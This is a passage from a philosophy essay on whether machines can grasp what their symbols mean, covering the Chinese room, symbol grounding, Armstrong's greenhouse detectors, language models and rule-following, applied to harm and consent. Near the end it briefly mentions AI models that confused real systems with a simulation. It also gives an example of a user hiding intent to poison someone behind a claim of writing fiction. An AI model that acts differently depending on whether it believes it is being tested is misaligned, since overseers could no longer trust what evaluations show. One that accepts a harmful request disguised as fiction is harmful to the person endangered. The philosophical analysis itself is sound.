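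Critics think functionalism attributes pain to far too many systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case that Lawrence Davis presented at MIT in 1974. For any functionalist theory of pain, he imagined a system of offices and telephone lines, perhaps inside a giant robot, that meets the theory's conditions. The staff calmly do their jobs, and none of them is hurt. If the theory is true, the robot is in real pain. Block proposed a similar case in 1978, in which the whole population of China telephones one another in the same pattern as the nerve cells firing in a person in pain. He asked whether it was plausible that the population as a whole could be in pain while no individual member felt any.

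David Cole answered such cases by reversing them. He imagined that each of his own nerve cells was conscious and knew what it was doing. The cells would find it implausible that squirting chemicals at one another could produce a mind that understood English, yet it does. Cole's example weakens the objection, because the individual callers in Block's telephone network may be no better placed to judge the whole than the cells are, but it doesn't show that the network would feel anything.

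The level of detail may also matter. Andy Clark accepts that a system built from large units might play the roles a functionalist theory describes and still feel nothing. He thinks functionalists should look at much finer structure, at the level of networks of nerve cells. On his view, a crude model of pain, with a box labelled "pain" between "injury" and "avoidance", would give us no reason to worry about the program containing it.

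Searle rejects the whole approach. Machines made of different materials can run the same program, so a description of the program leaves out the biological powers by which, he argues, brains cause mental states. He imagines a man who opens and closes water valves in the same pattern as the nerve cells firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, and says it is obvious that nothing there understands Chinese. If he is right, a simulation of someone's pain wouldn't hurt either. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, his verdict relies on the intuition that waterworks don't understand, which a functionalist would question.

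Even if functionalism is true, a program must be running to feel anything, so a printed copy would feel nothing. The structure that counts must also be the pattern of causes and effects in the machine, rather than our description of it. In the consent circuit, this pattern stays the same whether we call the circuit an "and" or an "or".

The exception would affect the argument's conclusion as well as premise 3. The linking premise L allows a computer access to whatever the form of its symbols determines. If form determines that a running program is in pain, the argument gives no reason to think the computer can't access that fact, though the computer might still fail to understand why pain is bad. The exception wouldn't help with the kidney file, because nothing about the circuit's computation could determine whether the donor had agreed.

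## Whether a machine's symbols can have meaning for it

A hospital's wiring, history and staff may make a high voltage in a circuit stand for consent, but according to the linking premise L, the circuit still has access only to the form of its symbols and whatever that form determines. Searle's Chinese room supports this premise. Critics have replied that Searle looked for understanding in the wrong place, that relations among symbols are enough for meaning, or that adding cameras and arms would give the symbols meaning. Since 2020, there has been a similar dispute about language models, the programs behind chatbots.

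### The Chinese room

Searle published the thought experiment in 1980, in response to claims that certain programs written at Yale understood the stories they answered questions about. He imagines himself alone in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a book of instructions in English. People outside push sheets of Chinese writing under the door. Searle doesn't know Chinese, but by following the book he can match the shapes on each sheet and send other characters back. Unknown to him, the sheets contain questions and his replies are correct answers, so the people outside think a Chinese speaker is inside.

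Suppose one question is whether a medicine would harm a small child. Searle sends back the characters for "yes, even one tablet", and a parent locks the bottle away. Searle has no idea that the exchange was about medicine, a child or harm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Searle's argument in three steps. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese. Searle could run it without understanding Chinese. Therefore, running a program isn't enough. Searle is attacking the view that a computer understands simply because it runs a certain program. He doesn't conclude that machines can't think, since he regards the brain as a machine that thinks.

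In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle traces the Chinese room argument to the principle that syntax isn't the same as semantics and isn't sufficient for it by itself. This is close to premise 2. In the room, the characters also have meanings that Chinese speakers have given them, but those meanings are no use to the man who handles the characters. The room therefore supports L as well, at least for a computer that only runs a program.

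Searle later raised a difficulty for premise 1 too. He argues that nothing in physics makes a voltage a 0 or a 1, so a machine has symbols only relative to someone who treats its states as symbols. On the textbook definition of computing, even the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He accepts that a stricter definition could exclude the wall, for instance by requiring the program's states to cause one another, but he thinks symbols would still depend on an observer.

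If he is right, premise 1 isn't quite a fact about the machine. We could repair it by saying that a computer's steps depend only on its voltages. Defenders of the argument would reply that a voltage no more contains consent than a symbol does. But the repaired premise is less specific to computers, since every physical thing responds only to physical causes.

### The systems reply

Many critics accept that the man in the room understands no Chinese but deny that this matters. According to what Searle called the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. The system also includes the instruction book, the boxes of characters and the paper on which he records intermediate steps.

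A Russian story from 1961 shows why this is attractive. In "The Game" by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium, where each of them does small calculations on binary numbers and passes the results to a neighbour. They keep this up for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Asking individual students would have been a poor way to find out what the stadium was doing. (Mickevich's hero draws the opposite moral, which is that simulated thinking isn't thinking.)

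Searle replied that he could memorise the instructions and the characters and do all the work in his head. He could then leave the room and hold conversations in the street. He would be the whole system, but he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" meant.

This answer assumes that any understanding in Searle's head would have to be his. Cole and Block think the situation would be more like two people sharing a head. Cole points out that if we ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What is your attitude toward Mao?", the answers won't give Searle's height or his opinions. A single program might also answer in both Chinese and Korean, drawing on different memories for each, and one of the Chinese answers might be "I don't know any Korean." Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, that understanding belongs to a mind distinct from whoever or whatever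 runs the program.

The physicist Roger Penrose finds such a disembodied understanding very implausible. The idea is certainly odd, but Cole needs only the weaker point that Searle's ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence that any other mind is ignorant of it. This point removes some of the support for L but does not affect premises 1 and 2. Even if there is a second mind, it also does not explain why the Chinese word for "harm" would be about harm for that mind, and not just a shape that goes with certain other shapes.

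### Meaning as relations among symbols

In the American Philosophical Association's newsletter, Rapaport contrasted syntax, which involves one domain, with semantics, which involves two. He thinks the contrast disappears once both domains are inside the same system, and he calls the result syntactic semantics.

Rapaport defines the syntax of a set as the properties of its members and the relations among them. The relation between the word "hamburger" and hamburgers isn't part of the syntax of a set of words, because hamburgers aren't in that set. But if we combine the words and the things they are about into a single set, the relation holds between two of its members, so it is part of the combined set's syntax. Rapaport therefore considers semantics a kind of syntax.

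A computer can't store a hamburger, only a representation of one. When a person sees or smells a hamburger, some of her nerve cells fire, and others fire when she hears the word. Rapaport argues that understanding the word consists in the connection between these two patterns, which both occur in her brain. A computer could likewise store words and camera images and connect them.

This leaves the question of how the system understands the images. Rapaport holds that there are two ways to understand anything. We can understand it in terms of something else, as a beginner understands German in terms of English, or we can get used to it. Explaining one thing in terms of another has to stop somewhere, so he concludes that all understanding ultimately depends on getting used to things.

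Rapaport demonstrates with rules for using unfamiliar marks. Anyone who has F2(A, B) may write A, or may write B. Anyone who has F3(A, B) and A may write B. After about a dozen such rules, most readers will want to know what the marks mean. He then reveals that F2 is "and", F3 is "if … then", and the whole system is ordinary logic in an odd notation. He believes that someone who worked with the marks for long enough would come to understand them without being told.

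On this account, "harm" would have meaning for a computer that connected the word in the right ways to representations of injuries, losses and frightened people. Premise 1 would still be true, because the computer would respond only to form. Premise 2 would be true of words alone but false of the whole system, because the system's form would include the relations that give the words their meaning.

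Searle objects that the representations are just more symbols. Rapaport accepts this and replies that "that's how semantics works", in brains as well as computers. But the objection can be pressed without relying on intuitions about symbols. Two computers could store exactly the same words, images and connections, even though one got its images from cameras in an emergency department and the other got them from a very realistic video game in which nobody is ever hurt. Only the first computer would have pictures of injured people.

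So the structure of U doesn't determine what the pictures depict. Rapaport can reply that a word has several kinds of meaning, as he says about an example of Putnam's. In that example, the word "water" plays the same role for people on Earth and people on a twin planet, where the liquid in the rivers is a different substance. Rapaport counts the word's role in people's heads as one kind of meaning and its relation to the liquid as another.

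But moral knowledge depends heavily on how symbols relate to the outside world. A hospital computer needs to be right about a patient's actual refusal, not about something that plays the same role in its memory. Premise 2 therefore still holds for moral knowledge, which is the case the argument needs. Rapaport himself says his account combines the systems reply with another reply, in which the computer has a body.

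### Cameras, bodies and grounding

According to the robot reply, a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, but one with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms could learn as a child does, by seeing and handling things. Supporters of this reply accept premises 1 and 2 but reject L. They hold that the computer would respond only to signals, but that those signals would come from real objects such as hamburgers.

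Searle answered by adding a ticker tape to the room. It carries digits from a video camera, and the instruction book now has rules for using them. The man doesn't know where the digits come from. They give him more work to do, but he understands no more Chinese than before.

Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that one kind of causal connection, through a little man who reads a tape, fails to give symbols meaning. Other kinds might succeed, although Fodor admitted that we don't know which. The philosopher Tim Crane thinks that if Searle began to act among Chinese people, he would soon work out what the symbols meant. That seems right, but Searle would be relying on what he already knew about food, weather and people. It is much less clear that something without that knowledge could start in the same way.

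In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this difficulty its usual name, the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell his example in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. People who read Chinese can interpret the dictionary, but the learner finds each word defined only by other words they don't understand. Harnad asks how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, without depending on outside interpreters.

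Harnad proposed building symbols from the senses. A system would need copies of the patterns that objects produce in its sensors, and detectors for the features that members of a category share. Words connected to these detectors are grounded directly. Other words can be grounded indirectly, through descriptions that use words already grounded. Someone who has seen horses and stripes but never a zebra can learn the word "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and will recognise the first zebra she sees.

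A robot would have to ground "harm" indirectly, at least in part. It might learn to detect cuts, burns and cries, but a hospital that sends out a kidney donor's file against his wishes may harm him without producing anything to see or hear. If harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the robot would need to ground "worse off", which covers lost friendships and missed chances as well as burns. Harnad's method could do this only if the definition of harm eventually comes down to things a sensor can detect, and philosophers don't agree on the definition.

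Harnad's own position has also become more demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2012 that a robot with grounded symbols would still lack the feeling of understanding. If access requires that feeling, then giving a computer cameras and arms doesn't refute L.

### When the wrong thing causes a symbol

Causal theories of content explain what a symbol is about by its connections with the world. Putnam used this idea in 1981 to argue that a brain kept in a vat, with a computer supplying all its experiences, couldn't wonder whether it was a brain in a vat. The brain would never have had contact with brains or vats, so its words "brain" and "vat" wouldn't refer to them.

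The simplest causal theory, that a symbol means whatever causes it, faces the problem that Ellerman raised with his fuel gauge. Suppose a robot nurse writes "pain" in a patient's record whenever the patient screams, and one evening he screams because his football team has scored. On this theory, the robot's "pain" means "pain or football", so the entry is correct. This is a serious problem here, because something that can't be wrong about harm can hardly be said to know about it.

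Defenders of causal theories have tried to separate the causes that determine a symbol's meaning from those that produce the symbol by mistake. Some suggest that a symbol means whatever causes it in normal conditions. This works only if we can say which conditions are normal without already assuming what the symbol means. Fodor suggested instead that mistaken uses depend on correct ones. On his view, football causes the robot to write "pain" only because pain does, but pain would still cause it to write "pain" even if football never did.

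Other philosophers explain a symbol's meaning by its function. A heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, but pumping is its function, because animals with hearts that pumped well survived. If engineers kept only those robots whose "pain" entries helped patients in pain, the symbol's function would be to indicate pain. A "pain" entry prompted by football would then be an error, just as a heart that doesn't pump is defective.

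All these theories make premise 2 true, since two symbols of the same form may have different causes or functions. None of them contradicts premise 1. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, adds that a running program isn't pure syntax, because it makes a machine do things. But premise 1 is only about what the machine's steps depend on, so she could accept it too. If some causal theory is correct, the weak point of the argument is L, because a robot could respond only to the form of its symbols and those symbols could still be about harm.

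### Armstrong's greenhouse

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks people have asked the wrong question about grounding. He asks how well a particular symbol matches a particular thing, rather than how symbols could have meaning in principle. His *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* gives a criterion. Let X be a variable inside a machine or a person, and let x be a feature of the world. X is a symbol for x in a set of environments E if and only if knowing X lets us predict x well within E.

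A March 2019 post, *syntax vs semantics alarm better example than thermostat*, applies this to an initially empty greenhouse made of sapphires. The feature x is whether a person is inside. Armstrong compares five detectors, beginning with an alarm that goes off when opening the door breaks an electric circuit.

| Detector | How an intruder could escape it | What could set it off wrongly |
|---|---|---|
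| Door alarm | Climb in through a window | The wind, an earthquake, or someone who opens the door and stays outside |
| Heat camera | Spray the lens with paint that blocks infrared | A bear |
| Human guard who looks in from time to time | Disguise himself as a table | A carefully planned deception |

The fourth detector, after the guard, is a person with plenty of time and money who does nothing but watch for intruders. The fifth is a superintelligent robot with the same task. All five will detect a careless burglar, but Armstrong thinks each can cope with a wider range of other situations than the one before it. The order isn't perfect, since the heat camera would spot the man disguised as a table. Even the robot would fail in some very contrived environments, so no symbol is perfectly grounded.

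This gives Armstrong an answer to the problem of error. The door alarm predicts whether the circuit is broken far better than it predicts whether anyone is inside, so if it stands for anything, it stands for the broken circuit. The guard, by contrast, can tell that someone is there from a face, a shadow or a cough, so the presence of a person predicts her belief better than any single pattern of light or sound does.

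We can measure how well X meets the criterion by the information it carries about x. Suppose someone is in the greenhouse on half of all nights. Before hearing the alarm, we lack one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. An alarm that rings exactly when someone is inside supplies the whole bit. One that is right on nine nights out of ten, whether or not anyone is there, supplies about 0.53 bits, and one that is right only half the time supplies none.

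An alarm that is wrong every night also gives us the full bit of information, since we need only reverse it. Similarly, in the hospital where a technician attached the wrong labels, a high voltage predicts refusal perfectly. By Armstrong's measure, the voltage is an excellent symbol for whether the patient agreed, yet the circuit releases the files of the patients who refused. A machine can therefore have a well-grounded symbol and still not use it in keeping with what it stands for.

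Armstrong's approach makes the question about "harm" testable. Suppose a program uses an internal variable to decide whether a request is harmful. If the variable only tracks the word "kill", the program will block a programmer who wants to kill a frozen process and miss a polite question about how much insulin an elderly aunt would fail to notice. We would then say that the variable stands for a word, much as the door alarm stands for a circuit. A better variable would classify both requests correctly, along with more unusual ones.

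Armstrong adds that a failure counts against a system only if the feature is well defined in the environment where it failed. He thinks the idea of a good person is clear enough in ordinary life but may not be in unusual situations. "Harm" is probably similar. A broken arm is a harm, but it is less obvious whether someone can harm the dead.

One reader commented below the first post that Armstrong had assumed what he needed to explain. A child learns what a cup is by using one, long before she has a word for it, whereas Armstrong starts with variables and asks only what they match. This is a real limit, because Armstrong measures only how good a system's evidence is, which is half of what access requires. His criterion does little to show whether the heat camera, or anything else, is thinking about people.

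### The octopus

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token by a long list of numbers, called a vector, and learns by predicting which token comes next. After each wrong prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's numbers slightly. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so the vector for "harm" will be close to the one for "injury".

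Unlike Searle's room, language models work by transforming vectors. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland held that brains do too, rather than moving symbols according to rules. They agreed with Searle that nothing in the room understood Chinese, but thought the reason was that it used the wrong method. They compared him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic. But Searle could also do the vector arithmetic by hand without learning what any of it was about, so the change of method doesn't by itself answer his argument.

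Premise 1 fits language models if we count numerical values as form. Premise 2 is harder to apply, because the models' vectors reflect how people use words, which rules out many interpretations that arbitrary labels like 0 and 1 would allow. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about whether reflecting word use is enough for meaning.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in the other's place. Bender and Koller say that the octopus has learned form, the observable side of language, but not the connections between words and things that they take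 meaning to require.

They expected the difference to show if a bear attacked the islander and she begged for advice on defending herself with some sticks. The octopus wouldn't be able to help, because it had never connected the word "stick" with sticks. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, gives two reasons to doubt this. First, very few people could give good advice about bears either, and we don't conclude that the rest don't know English. Second, the octopus might need only more text. If it had also listened to two islanders who were experts in fighting bears and talked about nothing else, it could have passed on their advice.

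Coelho Mollo and Millière note that current language models often give plausible answers to questions of this kind. They therefore change the story so that the islanders never notice the octopus. Intuitively, its messages still mean nothing to it. Gubelmann takes this to show that there are two grounding problems. An engineering problem arises when a system performs badly because it lacks contact with things. A philosophical problem remains even when the system performs perfectly.

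The octopus may save the islander's life by telling her that a certain berry will harm her, without having any idea of berries or illness. Anyone who accepts that description will also find L plausible for language models. But the warning repeats what people said after eating the berry or watching someone else eat it.

### Borrowed reference and functions

The history of words might be enough to connect them with things. We can refer to Aristotle although none of us has met him, because we got his name from people who got it from others, and so on back to those who knew him. Gubelmann reports that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen make a similar case for language models, whose words have a history in the text that people wrote. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) locates the connection inside the model. It argues that if a language model's states are grounded at all, this is because people's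 use of words to refer to things has left traces in language, which training can turn into stable relations among numbers.

If a model's words inherit their reference from its training text, its word "harm" refers to harm, because the people who wrote that text used the word for real injuries and losses. But a child who repeats "my uncle studies quarks" also refers to quarks, and we wouldn't say that she can think about them or has evidence about them. Similarly, inherited reference makes a model's sentences true or false without giving the model access to the facts that make them so.

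Coelho Mollo and Millière make a stronger claim. They distinguish five things people have called grounding and argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a system's states and the world, matters here. In their view, a model's states have this connection if training selected them because they respond to certain conditions in the world, and if they then influence what the model writes. This is a version of the theory that meaning depends on function.

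They see two ways in which a language model could meet the condition. The first is preference fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a trained model to give more of the answers that people rate highly. If the raters reward true answers, the adjustment favours internal states that track the facts. The second is ordinary training on text, in limited areas, because a model can predict some text well only if it gets the world right. One of their examples, as Gubelmann describes it, is matching words such as "cyan" to the numbers that specify colours on a screen.

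Next-word prediction and fine-tuning might each give a model an internal state that means "harm". A model that predicts the next word in a handbook of poisons does better if some internal state reflects which doses kill people. Fine-tuning looks more direct because raters can mark down answers that would get someone hurt, but they see only the text and mark down what strikes them as harmful. Training may therefore select a state because it tracks raters' disapproval, which usually but not always coincides with harm. The model would then resemble the computer that appeared to check for consent but only checked for signatures on form 12.

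Even if training did select for harm itself, Coelho Mollo and Millière wouldn't conclude that a language model understands anything, knows what it means or has any idea of truth. They think grounded states may be an important step towards knowledge but probably aren't enough for it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that grounding then explains little. If it isn't evidence of understanding, perhaps it explains the models' success, but they might have been just as successful without it.

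The objection is a fair complaint about what we gain from the theory, but it isn't a reason to think the theory false. Even the modest result matters for the argument from the T-scheme. If a state can be about harm because of how training produced it, then the form of a model's symbols isn't the only thing that determines what the model has access to, and L is too strong. Defenders of the argument could still say that being about harm isn't the same as being able to think about harm. They would then need to explain what thinking adds, and premises 1 and 2 don't help with that.

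Harnad isn't satisfied with either route. In *Vector Grounding?*, he answers Coelho Mollo and Millière by comparing language models to Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones. Language models can do far more, but he thinks that in both cases the words are grounded for us and not for the machine. For words to mean something to the model, at least a minimal set of them would have to be directly grounded, which requires the model to be able to recognise what they refer to and handle it in the world. Other words could then get their meaning through descriptions. A model with only text has only descriptions, like the learner with the Chinese dictionary. On this account, the word "harm" isn't grounded for such a model, however reliably the model uses it.

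### Whether there is a problem to solve

Gubelmann thinks the search for a connection between words and things is a mistake, because it assumes that each word gets its meaning by standing for something. Like Stahl, he follows Wittgenstein in tying meaning to use, and in particular to the norms by which a community uses its words. English speakers can use "this is a dog" to make a claim about an animal because they have rules for when such a claim is correct. They have no such rules for "tkr br drkg", so it means nothing. He argues that once we have described the rules, we don't need to find any further link between the word "dog" and dogs.

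People's norms leave patterns in what they write, and a language model can pick up these patterns. Gubelmann therefore expected no limit in principle to what such models could do with language, whereas Bender and Koller expected one. He counts the models' successes since 2022 as evidence for his view. Those successes do count against the prediction about the bear, but someone can give up that prediction and still believe that meaning requires contact with things, as the revised octopus story shows.

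Gubelmann has a separate argument about the inner workings of language models. Harnad's symbol grounding problem arose for theories on which the mind works with inner symbols, which Fodor called a "language of thought". Fodor believed in such symbols because they explained how people can produce endlessly many sentences and draw systematic inferences. Gubelmann sees no comparable reason to attribute inner symbols to language models, and so sees none that need grounding. Part of his evidence is that models did poorly at systematic inference in studies from 2023 and earlier. He says the argument would need another look if researchers found good reasons to attribute inner symbols to the models.

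This second argument seems weaker than the first. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a vector is about anything, and that question doesn't depend on a language of thought. We can ask the same about a fuel gauge, which has no language.

On Gubelmann's view about norms, the word "harm" in a model's output would be meaningful without any appeal to cameras, causes or functions. A model can learn that we may call a broken promise a harm, that we don't normally call a deserved criticism one, and that whoever admits to causing harm usually owes an apology or an explanation. Premise 2 would then matter much less, because a word's meaning would be a practice rather than an object that the word's form fails to pick out.

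L would survive in a different form, though, because producing sentences that fit a norm isn't obviously the same as following the norm. For example, a parrot that says "sorry" at the right moments hasn't apologised. Gubelmann says that whether language models can understand meaning remains an important question. His argument removes one reason to think they can't, but it doesn't show that they can.

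### Models that see and act

Many recent models work with more than text. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe vision-language models, which represent words and images as vectors in a single space. This is similar to Rapaport's idea of putting words and representations of things into one system. The vector for the word "bruise" can be near the vectors for pictures of bruises, and the model can use one to find the other.

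For Searle, pictures would only give the computer more symbols to process. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Training on text can select a model's internal states for what they indicate about the world, so images and bodies aren't necessary. They aren't sufficient because a camera only supplies more inputs, and the states that result may not have the function of indicating anything. Adding a robot arm wouldn't guarantee that function either.

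By Harnad's standard, a machine's symbols might have meaning for it. A robot that could pick out cups, bandages and bleeding patients, and do the right things with them, would meet a requirement that he says no model trained only on text can. Its word "harm" could then be grounded indirectly, through descriptions that refer to things it recognises. The robot would still lack feeling, which Harnad came to think meaning also requires.

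By Armstrong's criterion, cameras and tools are useful but not essential. A model that has only the user's words can be misled by them. If someone who wants to poison his aunt says that he is writing a novel, the model's variable for harm may track whether the text is about fiction rather than whether anyone is in danger. A model that can look up records, examine a photograph or ask a colleague has several independent signs of the same fact, like the guard who relies on faces, shadows and coughs.

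But more signs help only if the model uses them well. Claude Mythos 5 had tools and a real internet connection but still mistook real systems for parts of a simulation, whereas Anthropic's internal research model eventually recognised that its target was real. Both models processed only tokens, but by Armstrong's criterion the research model's state was a better symbol for "this is a real system" on that occasion.

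Premise 1 is as true of these models as of Turing's three-rule machine, and premise 2 is true of their tokens. But the models cast doubt on L. A defender of L can insist that even a robot that recognised injuries, checked its impressions and corrected its mistakes would have access only to form. The robot's behaviour couldn't refute this claim, but premises 1 and 2 don't support it, and the Chinese room supports it only for someone who already agrees that the tape from the camera makes no difference.

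## Whether human beings face the same limit

Nerve cells don't respond to meanings either. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle quotes a report by researchers who studied the frog's eye in the 1950s. It describes a nerve fibre that starts firing when the sharp edge of an object moves into its field of view and comes to rest there. The object can be lighter or darker than the background, and its edge can have any shape, so the fibre would fire for a scrap of black paper as well as for a fly. If a computer has no access to what its symbols stand for because its steps depend only on their form, it is hard to see how a frog or a human being could have more access to meaning.

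This is the parity objection: whatever limit the argument from the T-scheme finds in machines holds for human beings as well. We can state it exactly by rewriting the argument for a nurse:

1. What the nurse's brain does depends only on the physical properties of its signals, such as their timing, strength and location.
2. Those properties do not fix what the signals stand for.
3. Whether the nurse acts morally depends on facts beyond the signals, such as whether a patient has consented.
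4. Knowing whether she acts morally requires access to those facts.
5. If what her brain does depends only on the physical properties of its signals, she has access only to those properties and to whatever they determine.
6. Therefore, the nurse cannot know whether she acts morally.

Most of us are more certain that a nurse can know it is wrong to operate on someone who has refused than we are of any premise on this list. People who raise the parity objection therefore treat the conclusion as a reason to reject a premise, and premise 5 is the obvious candidate. But premise 5 is the linking premise L applied to brains, so anyone who rejects it and keeps L has to explain how computers differ from brains.

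A second version of the objection is that people can check a representation only against other representations. To find out whether "the patient has consented" is true, the nurse might look at the form, ask the patient, or recall yesterday's conversation. These give her a sight, a sentence, and a memory, which are all representations too. She can compare them with one another, but she can't compare the sentence directly with the fact. A computer that compares a field in a record with a scanned form seems to be in the same position.

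This version is weaker because the fact that the nurse learns about the patient's consent through her experiences doesn't mean she is aware only of those experiences. Someone who reads a letter through spectacles is reading the letter. We could say the same about a machine and its cameras, but we would need a further reason, because a camera image might be only more data to the machine.

### Ann, Bo and Cy

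In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam argues that we can reinterpret a whole language. His argument supports premise 2 for people as well as machines. An example with just three people shows how it works.

Suppose that someone has harmed Ann, and that Bo and Cy are fine. On the ordinary interpretation, each name refers to its bearer and "harmed" applies only to Ann. A second interpretation shifts every name by one place, so that "Ann" refers to Bo, "Bo" to Cy, and "Cy" to Ann. It also shifts "harmed", which now applies to whoever comes one place after a harmed person, and so only to Bo.

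| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | Shifted interpretation | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ann is harmed" | "Ann" refers to Ann; "harmed" applies to Ann | "Ann" refers to Bo; "harmed" applies to Bo | true |
| "Bo is harmed" | "Bo" refers to Bo; "harmed" applies to Ann | "Bo" refers to Cy; "harmed" applies to Bo | false |
| "Cy is harmed" | "Cy" refers to Cy; "harmed" applies to Ann | "Cy" refers to Ann; "harmed" applies to Bo | false |

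The result doesn't depend on who was harmed. Write π for the shift, so that π(Ann) is Bo, π(Bo) is Cy, and π(Cy) is Ann. Let H be the set of people to whom "harmed" ordinarily applies, and let π(H) be the set we get by shifting each member of H. Because π never sends two people to the same place, the following holds for any person x:

> x is in H if and only if π(x) is in π(H).

Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value. Longer sentences built with "and", "or" and "not" keep theirs too, since their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. "Someone is harmed" and "everyone is harmed" also keep theirs, because the shift leaves nobody out. We can shift relations in the same way. If Cy harmed Ann, then "Cy harmed Ann" is still true on the shifted interpretation, but "Cy" now refers to Ann and "Ann" to Bo, so "Cy" no longer refers to the culprit and "Ann" no longer refers to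 the victim.

On the shifted interpretation, "Ann" refers to Bo, and "harmed" means "comes one place after a harmed person." Bo fits that description, so "Ann is harmed" is still true, but it is now about Bo, who isn't hurt, rather than Ann, who needs help.

This threatens human reference because a nurse could know every true sentence about the three people without knowing anything that rules out the shifted interpretation. She may protest that by "Ann" she means Ann. But "'Ann' refers to Ann" is one more sentence, and it stays true if we shift "refers" to match. Tarski's equivalences don't help either:

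> "Ann is harmed" is true if and only if Ann is harmed.

This is correct on both interpretations, as long as we use the same one throughout. A person who relied only on sentences would be no better able to know moral significance than a computer that had stored all those sentences.

Externalists answer that people don't rely only on sentences. On a causal theory, the nurse's word "Ann" refers to Ann because her use of the name goes back to people who knew Ann, just as our use of "Aristotle" goes back to people who knew Aristotle. Bo has no such place in the history of the name "Ann". Putnam objected that this theory is also made of words, and that we can shift what "cause" refers to along with the rest. David Lewis replied in 1984 that the theory requires the causal relations themselves to hold, not just a sentence about them to be true. This seems right, just as steel holds up a bridge whether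 or not the engineer can prove that her word "steel" refers to steel.

The nurse can't prove that causal relations fix the reference of her words, because she would have to state the proof in words that Putnam could reinterpret. But she doesn't need a proof to think about Ann. To know that Ann is harmed, she needs good evidence, such as a broken wrist. Most people know things like this without ever having heard of a theory of reference.

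Accepting the externalist answer means giving up premise 5, because it allows the nurse access to something that the signals in her brain don't determine. The answer also doesn't depend on nerve cells. Ann's electronic record may be connected to Ann through her wristband, her blood samples and the clerk who typed in her name, so a defender of L can't use this answer for people and then refuse, without argument, to consider it for machines.

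### Going on in the same way

A similar problem arises for rules. Before a dinner party, the playwright Jean Kerr gave her three sons a list of things they must not do. The list didn't mention the daisies on the table, and the boys ate them. Seo and Thorson (2022) use this story in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* to introduce the difference between knowing the words of a rule and knowing how to apply it.

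Seo and Thorson treat people and computers alike. They assume that a Turing machine can compute anything that can be computed in the physical world, and that human moral reasoning is computation too. They add that we learn very little from calling a person a physical Turing machine until someone describes how the machine works. They are mainly concerned with the difference between being governed by a rule and following one. The laws of physics govern a falling rock, which can't make a mistake, whereas a diner working out a tip is following a rule and can get the percentage wrong.

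Their main example comes from Wittgenstein. We teach a child to continue the series 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, and she correctly goes on to 20. When we ask her to start from 1000, she writes 1000, 1004, 1008. We object, and she answers that she is still following the same rule, which was to add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that. Nothing in her earlier answers rules this out. Writing our own rule as a computer program won't settle the matter, because someone has to follow further rules to read the program, and the computer that runs it may have a fault.

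Wittgenstein concluded that nobody can follow a rule purely in private. If a person could, following the rule would be the same as thinking she was following it. Seo and Thorson therefore hold that a community with a shared language sets the standard of correctness. A child learns from people who show her examples and correct her what counts as going on in the same way, much as a basketball player learns to take a free throw.

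On this account, nothing inside the child's head makes 1002 the right answer, so brains have no advantage over chips in that respect. The test is whether someone has taken part in a community's practice. Seo and Thorson thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had not taken part in one. A rule governed its output, but it had learned from a fixed body of text, with no other speakers to question and correct its usage. They saw nothing to prevent a future machine from taking part.

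Their verdict doesn't automatically apply to later models. Developers now adjust chatbots using people's ratings, and users correct them during conversations. Both are correction of a sort, although a chatbot that accepts every correction contributes little to the discussion.

The community account fits ethics less well than arithmetic. Nearly everyone agrees about the number after 1000 in the series, but people disagree about abortion and capital punishment, and Seo and Thorson admit that there may be no agreed community to consult. Agreement can also be mistaken. If the correct use of "wrong" were whatever a community accepted, the first person to call slavery wrong in a slave-owning society would have been misusing the word. Seo and Thorson can reply that communities revise their moral rules by discussing them, so the critic was taking part in the practice and not breaking its rules. But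 then her neighbours' agreement at the time can't have been what made her right.

They also worry that if machines did join in, ones that reason quickly and are easy to copy might come to dominate the discussion, and moral rules could gradually change to suit them. If a community's agreement is the only standard, it is hard to explain why this change would be for the worse.

### Kripke's calculator

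The philosopher Saul Kripke sharpened Wittgenstein's problem in 1982 with an invented operation called "quus":

> x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise, x quus y = 5.

A bookkeeper has never added a number as large as 57, so all her past answers fit both plus and quus. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, what makes 125 correct and 5 incorrect, given what she meant by "plus" before? It isn't enough that her brain is arranged so that she will say 125, because her brain is also arranged so that she sometimes forgets to carry a digit. When she does, the answer she is disposed to give isn't the one she should give.

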